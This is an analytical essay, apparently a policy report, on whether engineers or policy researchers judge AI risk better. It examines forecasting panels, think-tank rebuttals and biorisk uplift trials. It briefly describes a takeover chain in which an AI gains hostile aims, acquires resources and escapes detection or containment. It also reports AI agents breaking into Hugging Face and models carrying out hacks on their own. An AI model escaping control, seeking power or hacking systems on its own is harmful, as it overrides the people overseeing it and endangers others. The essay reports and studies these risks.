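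Assessments of Coxon's competence varied widely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called him a low-level employee who had spent four months at Anthropic. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejected his forecast but defended his competence. Marcus wrote that Coxon had already worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years, and that some false accounts of his career may have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon said he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. An aide could have found out most of this in an hour.

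Marcus also pointed out that Coxon was in a good position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but that some of his other claims lay outside his expertise. Experience of pretraining is relevant to how quickly models will improve, but much less so to whether governments would notice a dangerous system in time or whether an AI could get hold of weapons.

Many commentators instead looked at the interests behind the claims. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026). Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and his resignation makes that explanation less likely. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, argued that the heads of AI companies use apocalyptic language to avoid regulating themselves and to delay government rules. If he is right,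 their statements are weaker evidence of danger, but the danger could still be real. His proposals, stricter testing by companies and laws from Congress, do not depend on whether the danger is real.

This evidence gives an outsider good reason to believe that many people who build AI sincerely fear it, since colleagues can confirm their sincerity. It is much weaker support for any particular probability, because a figure like 10% is a forecast with no track record.

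### The reply from the Center for Data Innovation

On 16 September the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes restrictive technology laws, published a reply by its director, Daniel Castro, titled *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. Castro asked where the 10% figure came from and argued that it has no empirical basis, because no AI system has ever set out to exterminate humanity and there is no record from which to calculate how often that happens.

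This premise is about statistics, so a reader can judge it without knowing any machine learning. Castro is right that nobody can derive the number from past cases, but that is true of any disaster that has never happened, including a full-scale nuclear war, and governments still have to decide how seriously to take those. Without past cases, a tiny probability is as hard to justify as one of 10%.

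His next argument is more technical. He wrote that AI could cause extinction only if a system became vastly more capable, acquired aims that conflict with human interests, gained autonomy and resources, escaped detection or containment, and overcame whatever obstacles remained. If these five steps were equally likely, each given the earlier ones, each would need a probability of about 63% for the total to reach 10% (0.63^5 ≈ 0.10). At 50% each, the total would be about 3%.

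The arithmetic cannot show who is right. The later probabilities could be high, because a vastly more capable system would also find it easier to gain resources and escape detection. And anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing the path to it into more steps. But a legislator could use the list to ask Hubinger and Castro which step they disagree about, which would be more informative than asking each for an overall probability.

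Castro accepted that researchers had demonstrated parts of this chain, but only "in controlled settings". That was already out of date. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and that Anthropic disclosed in the same month that three of its models had also carried out hacks on their own. Neither incident came close to completing the chain, but they weaken his premise, and a newspaper reader could have pointed this out.

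Castro also argued that AI is less mature than extinction scenarios assume, because driverless cars work only under defined conditions and household robots remain limited. Both facts were easy to check, but they concern machines that move about, while Coxon's warning was partly about hacking. Castro wrote that AI models had shown they could find and exploit weaknesses in existing software, and he wanted a national programme to defend against this. That ability is more relevant to the first steps of his chain than the limits of household robots.

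He also argues from history. People once feared that tiny self-copying machines would consume the world, or that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. He cites Hodan Omaar's 2023 testimony to a Senate forum about doomsday scenarios, given on behalf of his colleagues at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center's parent organisation. Physicists dismissed the fear about the collider because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years without harm. Nobody has a comparable argument about superintelligent AI, so past false alarms are only weak reassurance.

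Castro's conclusion depends most on the premise that greater capability may make AI safer. A more capable model could be better at recognising dangerous actions and following rules, and could help researchers find flaws in safeguards. Castro concluded that the evidence does not show that growing capability "inevitably makes AI harder to control". He is probably right about that, but Hubinger and Christiano had not said it was inevitable. Christiano predicted that people would lose control if they built superintelligence without better alignment methods. To answer him, Castro would have needed evidence that such methods will be ready in time. He offered plausible ways AI could help, which are a reason for research but a rather weak basis for deciding against a slowdown.

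### Brookings and the pace of progress

Brookings published several responses in September. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote about making AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. His argument assumes only that these systems could do serious harm, which is a modest technical premise. Brookings also used people with more technical knowledge. Its podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, on whether runaway AI is a realistic danger, featured Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, and Elham Tabassi, an engineer who had led work on AI risk at the government's standards institute.

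Brookings had taken a position on the technical questions more than a year earlier. In *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), Mark MacCarthy argued that companies were not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, so policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. He accepted that nobody had worked out how to align a superintelligent system, so his case for waiting rested almost entirely on technical premises about the pace of progress.

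One claim was that making models larger had "hit a wall". As evidence he cited GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 as only a modest improvement. It made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for an older model. The Stanford guide's second question is useful here, because the figure came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI had selected because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong, so it did not mean that 37% of ordinary answers were false. The comparison also showed a sizeable improvement, which does not support the claim that progress had stalled.

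MacCarthy also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This was respectable evidence of expert agreement, but on a narrower question than the one he needed to answer. Companies could add new methods as well as scale up old ones, and a system might become dangerous without matching human intelligence in everything. A reader without technical training could have noticed both gaps by comparing the survey question with his conclusion.

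Another piece of evidence was harder for an outsider to assess. Researchers at Apple had found that "reasoning" models failed completely on complicated versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At roughly ten tokens a move, writing that out needs more than 300,000 tokens. The models could produce at most about 64,000, so they could not have given a full answer however well they reasoned. But they also failed on smaller puzzles whose solutions would have fitted within that limit, so the result still had some value as evidence.

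Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, drew wide attention to this flaw. He wrote *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with help from an AI model, partly as a joke, and it contained mistakes of its own. His most damaging point was that some of Apple's other puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models as wrong for not solving them. Checking that takes logic and care more than experience of training models.

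MacCarthy's strongest claim was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By September 2026, Axios was reporting large advances within a year in AI's ability to speed up AI research. The claim may have been true when he made it, but policymakers could not have relied on it for long. The rise from 8% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that the wider claim that progress had slowed has not held up either.

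### Whether the authors' training made a difference

Neither Castro nor MacCarthy is known for building or testing AI models, but that explains only some of the faults in their arguments. Castro has a master's degree in information security and used to work at a software research institute, so he is closer to the subject than most think-tank staff. Yet a careful editor with no technical training could have caught the three main weaknesses of his essay: he used a fact that was two months out of date, cited evidence about cars in an argument partly about hacking, and answered a stronger claim than his opponents had made.

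MacCarthy has a doctorate in philosophy and took his technical premises from experts, including Marcus, Yann LeCun and the 475 surveyed researchers. LeCun then worked for Meta, which the article discloses as a donor to Brookings. Relying on these experts was reasonable, and an engineer who trusted them would have made the same mistake about the pace of progress. A machine-learning researcher reading the draft would probably have known what the 37% measured and might have questioned the Apple puzzles. MacCarthy would then have written more cautiously, and perhaps left out "not a shred".

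Both men's advice depends on whether people can keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's, and more technical training would not have settled that question. Hubinger works on it full time and thinks there is no plan for keeping control. Marcus also knows the field well, and he thinks the fear of extinction by 2030 is absurd.

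## Whether technical and policy experts forecast AI differently

If people who build AI systems have a better sense of where the technology is going, their forecasts should differ from policy researchers' forecasts and be more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has run two projects that help test this. In one, technical and policy experts forecast the same events. In the other, people recruited for their knowledge of a subject competed with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts and are usually generalists.

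### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. About once a month, its members answer forecasting questions, such as what share of American work hours AI will assist in 2030 or what the best score by a model will be on a hard mathematics test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

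The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. One expert called a scenario of rapid progress "unhinged", while another saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI".

Experts' professions did little to predict their forecasts. The forecasts showed no clear sign that economists doubt AI or that company employees overrate it, though both groups have those reputations. The difference between experts and the public was much clearer. The median expert thought AI would assist 18% of work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public, and the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts.

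### 32 differences out of 408

The claim that the four professions agree is based on a count of statistical tests. Murphy and colleagues used the 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Many of these covered several years or required low, middle and high estimates, which made 68 forecasts in all. The four groups form six pairs, so there were 68 × 6 = 408 comparisons.

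If all the groups held the same views, each test would still have had a 5% chance of finding a significant difference, so about 20 of the 408 tests would be expected to find one. In fact, 32 did (7.8%), which Murphy and colleagues consider similar to chance.

That conclusion would be doubtful if the 408 comparisons were independent, because chance alone would produce 32 or more differences only about 1% of the time. But the comparisons overlap heavily. A computer scientist whose middle estimate for 2030 is high will usually give a high upper estimate too, so one accidental difference can appear in several tests. Similarly, if the economists who joined happened to be pessimistic, they would differ from all three other groups at once. As a rough illustration, if all the forecasts on each question rose and fell together, there would be only 14 × 6 = 84 separate comparisons, and the number of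 false positives could easily be anywhere from 10 to 30. On that assumption, 32 differences would not be unusual, though a few of them may still be real.

The groups may differ even where the tests found no difference, because small groups make real differences hard to detect. On average, a randomly chosen expert expected more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no gap. If computer scientists and policy researchers differed by that much, a test with 76 of one and 119 of the other would miss the difference about half the time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The total of 32 also covers all six pairs of groups, and only 68 of the 408 tests compared computer scientists with policy researchers. A moderate gap between those two groups could in principle account for most of the 32, but a large gap is unlikely because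 it would probably have produced many more.

### Who counts as a policy expert

The panel's policy group is not a sample of non-technical staff. More than half of its members work at organisations such as Brookings, RAND, CSET, AI Now, GovAI, IAPS and Epoch AI, and several of these employ people who have trained or tested models. The institute sorted people by their current employer, so a machine-learning researcher who had moved to a think tank would count as a policy expert, even if the institute had found that person through a well-known technical paper.

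LEAP thus compares computer scientists with a policy group with mixed training. If the policy group's technically trained members forecast like computer scientists and its lawyers did not, the group's average would hide part of the difference. Nobody seems to have split the policy group by training, which would most directly test whether a think tank's lawyers and engineers forecast AI differently.

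The surveys may also bring the groups' forecasts closer together, because each question comes with background information and, where possible, past figures. A lawyer who sees a benchmark's recent scores before forecasting the next one has some of what an engineer would know. This makes LEAP a better guide to how policy researchers forecast when well briefed than to how they would forecast unaided.

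The people who agreed to take part may be unusually alike as well. In the first survey, 28% of the experts had some tie to effective altruism, on a deliberately broad definition, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these people less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall forecasts, but the tests between groups used unweighted data. An economist and a programmer who have spent years reading the same arguments about AI may well forecast alike. (The project itself received money from Open Philanthropy.)

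*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a longer survey of fewer people. The survey took about eight hours on average, and its respondents included 69 economists, 27 AI company employees and 25 policy researchers. Differences between groups were small compared with differences within them. However, most of the analysis combines the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts", and groups of 27 and 25 would have been too small to reveal anything but a very large gap.

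In their analysis, most of the experts' disagreement about the economy in 2050 came from differing views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from when such AI would arrive. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expects 5.3%. Experience of training models is not much help in deciding which forecast is more likely.

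### A question that LEAP misdescribed

The institute initially misreported one of LEAP's headline results. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning a world in which AI can outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cancer cures. Readers on an online forum then found in the appendix that the institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened.

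The share of votes that someone expects an outcome to get can differ from the probability they give it. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would if it did not. The panellist should then expect 21.5% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%), more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress.

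After readers complained, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The question is odd but sensible, because the institute wants to score its forecasts, and it can count votes even though people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

The new wording could not correct the answers already given. The question was more than three pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted answering as if it asked for a probability. Others probably did the same, so the 23% may mix answers to two different questions. The readers also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since it included robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. They also said that panellists who expected less progress had no suitable option.

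The mistake has little effect on the comparison of professions, because it concerns only one of the 14 questions. But a policy analyst who quoted the 23% as a probability in November 2025 would have been wrong despite repeating the report accurately. The report had 23 authors, including computer scientists at several leading universities. A reader could have spotted the error without any knowledge of machine learning by comparing the sentence with the question it summarised.

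### Accuracy in the Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. Some were superforecasters and others were experts recruited for their knowledge of one of these subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field.

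The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So subject knowledge and forecasting skill each seem to have helped, and neither was clearly better than the other.

However, individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. An aide who needs a forecast would therefore probably gain more from combining several people's answers than from finding the right kind of expert.

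Experts did have an advantage on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. The first three are scores on standard benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts), and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
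|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which is some evidence that knowing the subject helps. But both groups thought each result unlikely, and a legislator who had listened to either would have prepared for slower progress than occurred. The four results are also closely related, so anyone who expected language models to improve quickly after 2022 would have done well on all of them, even without a deeper understanding.

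The climate questions suggest another explanation, which is that experts tend to be optimistic about their own field. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Four results are too few to show whether the AI experts understood something that the superforecasters missed or shared a general optimism that happened to be right about AI.

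### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In a separate survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress over the coming year. Epoch AI reviewed their answers. Most participants had found the survey through the website AI Digest, and nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were almost as close on a test of machine-learning engineering. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises much like the practice networks in the hospital brief, they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. Some forecasters had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

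The forecasters did worse on most questions about the world outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on such questions. They may also have done worse because revenue and public opinion are subjects for economists and pollsters, but two questions are too few to establish this.

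The review did not compare participants by training. It compared those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later, and found no significant difference in accuracy on the benchmarks. People who disagree about the next decade can still make similar forecasts for the next year. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-moving scenario "AI 2027", reports that one of the group's staff came 10th out of 413 and another 16th. Those are good results, but they cover only the staff who agreed to be named.

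The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the accuracy of LEAP's four professions as more questions are settled, but does not appear to have published any scores yet. The panel as a whole has underestimated progress on several measures of capability. In late 2025 the median expert thought the best model would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and a later set could be harder.

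FrontierMath is stronger evidence because it is much larger. The median LEAP expert had forecast a score of 75% by the end of 2030, but the best score was already 94% in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panellist, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so this finding favours his earlier view, but he also lists his own mistakes, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026.

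The company heads' record makes it harder to dismiss their statements as marketing. They see models before the public does, which may help them forecast more than a technical degree would. LEAP's industry group, in which only 20 of the 76 people worked for the five leading companies, did not stand out in the same way. The company heads' record is better on AI's capabilities than on its social effects. Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period has not ended, but Todd found no large effect on employment so far, as most forecasters had expected.

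Superforecasters have since become less cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. On a scale up to 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who are generalists, closed much of the gap in only nine months, presumably because they could see the same results as everyone else. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

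### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, of which people had solved only one when LEAP began. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd reports that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the motion of fluids, appeared in September 2026. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, after his article.

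There is good evidence that the panel underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Its 20% forecast works out at about 4% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2030, but the Navier–Stokes solution came only about a year after the survey, and the Riemann proof came two months later. A single event could not show that the forecast was wrong, but the evidence includes the early timing of both results and the results on FrontierMath.

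People with technical training had done no better. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, nearly all of whom would count as technical staff. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054, which was wrong by almost three decades. This forecast is not strictly comparable with LEAP's, which also counted substantial help from AI.

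The LEAP panellists who thought a solution likely most often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Most of the doubters did not mention this claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said that June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The executive turned out to be much closer to the truth, although he had an obvious interest and the mathematician knew the problems well and had no AI product to sell. The Navier–Stokes solution was published by OpenAI, however, not Google DeepMind.

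### Forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP asked about the most serious risks in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

The panel also considered a far worse event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 1% and 2% if it is slow. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is well above the panel's, since it is for a worse outcome, human extinction, within only ten years. But the panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in in July, and its forecasts may have risen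 since. The institute's summary combines all the experts' forecasts, so it does not show whether the computer scientists were more worried than the policy researchers.

In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research and how they responded to arguments about catastrophic risk. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources because these are useful for almost any goal. The experts who were least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may look for the arguments. Either way, many people who understand how AI systems work had not studied the arguments that these systems are dangerous, and a policy researcher at GovAI or IAPS might know those arguments better.

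Goldman's track-record test is little help in choosing between such people, because good forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament did not tend to agree about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the others, so a legislator who consulted only them would hear much the same range of views about extinction as one who consulted everybody.

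## Two risk claims traced from experiment to policy

When a policy organisation makes a weak claim about AI, critics often blame its lack of engineers. Two well-documented cases help test this explanation. In 2023 several organisations cited research when warning that language models could help people make biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability, and think tanks passed the news on to policymakers. Outsiders later re-examined the evidence for both claims and found that it supported only part of what people had concluded from it.

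### An audit of the citations

In September 2023 GovAI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper on whether companies should let anyone download their most powerful models. A developer cannot recall a model after releasing it this way, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. The paper's reasons for holding some models back included the danger that they could help people with biological weapons. A few weeks later a pseudonymous blogger looked up the paper's sources on that subject.

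The blogger wanted evidence that a model tells people something they could not easily find with a search engine or in a textbook, and that a lack of information, rather than of materials or laboratory skill, stops people from making such weapons. The blogger concluded that none of the sources provided good evidence of this.

Some of the sources were only background on AI in science, and others were statements by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, had worked with experts who spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone. This judgement was directly relevant, but readers could not check it because Anthropic had not published the data. Another source was an essay that listed ways language models might help and described the risks as "still largely speculative".

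The remaining source was an experiment in which MIT students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them a good deal of relevant information, but there was no control group of similar students attempting the same task with only a search engine. The researchers therefore could not tell how much difference the chatbots had made. If the students with chatbots had found eight of ten important facts, for example, students with a search engine might have found only two, or they might also have found eight.

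The GovAI paper cited this experiment twice. It also cited the essay and a statement from a biosecurity meeting, which both cited the experiment too. The Center for AI Safety used the experiment in a separate paper on catastrophic risks. As in the copying problem Goldman described, all these references led back to one study, and that study could not answer the question.

The blogger also wrongly described GovAI's paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. The paper said that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release, "at least initially", and that developers should hold a model back if the risks outweighed the benefits. A footnote added that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky. When readers pointed this out, the blogger admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the paper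 combined dangers from the indefinite future with recommendations for the present. The correction makes GovAI's policy position more moderate than the audit suggested, but does not improve the evidence.

### The researchers' reply

Some of the same researchers published a second experiment while the blogger was still writing. Its participants had studied some biology and used an openly available model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. This experiment had no search-engine group either.

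One of the paper's authors replied to the audit online, agreeing that a control group would have made the study much more rigorous and saying the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism, but maintained that future ones would. In the author's view, language models are useful mainly as cheap expert tutors, and people who think the models will not help with weapons should ask themselves whether they would also bet that the models will have no effect on drug research.

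The argument about tutors is reasonable, and AI has since become much more useful in biology. But the argument would have been just as strong without the experiment. The author also partly conceded this, explaining that a demonstration makes the point clearer to policymakers than an argument does. That reason is worrying, because a vivid demonstration without a control group is most likely to mislead people who don't know why a control group matters.

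Another biosecurity researcher offered a different defence of the field, arguing that some of the evidence that persuades specialists would be dangerous to publish, so the public record looks weaker than the case they have seen. The researcher admitted that specialists can misread secret evidence, and that secrecy makes such errors hard to correct. The blogger thought that organisations with secret evidence should invite critics they trust to examine it, and pay them for their time. Hiring engineers would not solve this problem for a think tank unless the engineers could see the secret evidence.

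A lack of technical training does not explain the missing control groups. Kevin Esvelt, the senior author of both experiments, is an MIT biologist known for his work on gene editing. The second team also retrained a language model, so at least some of its members had hands-on experience of machine learning. The flaw was in the research method, and students of medicine, psychology and economics learn about control groups early. Machine-learning engineers have no special advantage here, since they mostly compare models with one another and seldom run experiments on people.

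GovAI's authors also didn't need to understand language models to notice the problem, because anyone who read how the researchers ran the first experiment could see that every student had used a chatbot. The lead author, Elizabeth Seger, had trained in the philosophy of science.

### Experiments with control groups

Researchers soon began to run better studies, with control groups. In RAND's experiment of January 2024, language models made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. OpenAI published another study in the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

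In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research up to the end of 2024. They found it immature, often speculative and limited in its methods, and concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk. Because of these weaknesses, the research had neither demonstrated a risk nor ruled one out. Some of the reviewers worked for Cohere, which sells language models.

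Models then improved quickly. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic found in tests that its models noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. This finding contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, although trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

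Two much larger studies appeared in February 2026, and their headline results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores available, the novices with models beat the experts.

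These are large effects, but a novice could get many of the answers by copying them from a model. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices added little and sometimes made the answers worse. The comparison with experts may also favour the novices, who had plenty of time, whereas the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model. The study is strong evidence that 2025 models could give beginners expert-level answers, but it did not test whether beginners could use those answers in a laboratory.

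### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory run by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading language models without safety filters, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

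Four of the 77 people with access to language models (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The result is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one, so a headline saying that AI does not help novices would go too far. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed, but so few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. They calculated that a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if models had tripled them.

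Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell survival task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

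The trial also didn't test whether participants could obtain a laboratory and materials, as a criminal would have to, because the researchers supplied both. The models they used are now more than a year old. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which 33 biologists with doctoral-level training planned a biological attack on paper, support this. Those with AI models scored significantly higher than those with only the internet (0.64 against 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1), although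 even the best plans would not have fully worked. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with experts in a laboratory.

The choice of control group also determines which question a study answers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial from November that compared how much novices were helped by Beam, the company's new model, and by Kimi K3, an existing Chinese one. The difference was not statistically significant. This is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether its release would add to the existing danger. But everyone in the trial used AI, so it would give the same result if both models were very helpful or both were useless. An aide would not know about this limitation after reading only that a controlled study had found "no significant uplift".

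### From experiments to probabilities

A legislator could not learn how likely an attack is from even a perfect experiment. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters tried to estimate the risk. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a hard troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute found that a model had already done so by April 2025.

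GovAI also published a more explicit estimate in 2025, written by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, and reviewed by experts and superforecasters. In his scenario, AI gives substantial help to people with a science degree, and the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from about 0.15% to 1%. He estimated that this increase would cause roughly 12,000 expected deaths a year. That figure averages many years without an attack and a rare year with more than a million deaths (12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million). A reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate the total, which nobody could do with the citations in the 2023 paper. But the estimate assumes that AI gives substantial help, and the laboratory trial found no such effect in novices.

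The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results. The table gives each group's median forecast of how many participants would complete the main tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With language models |
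|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
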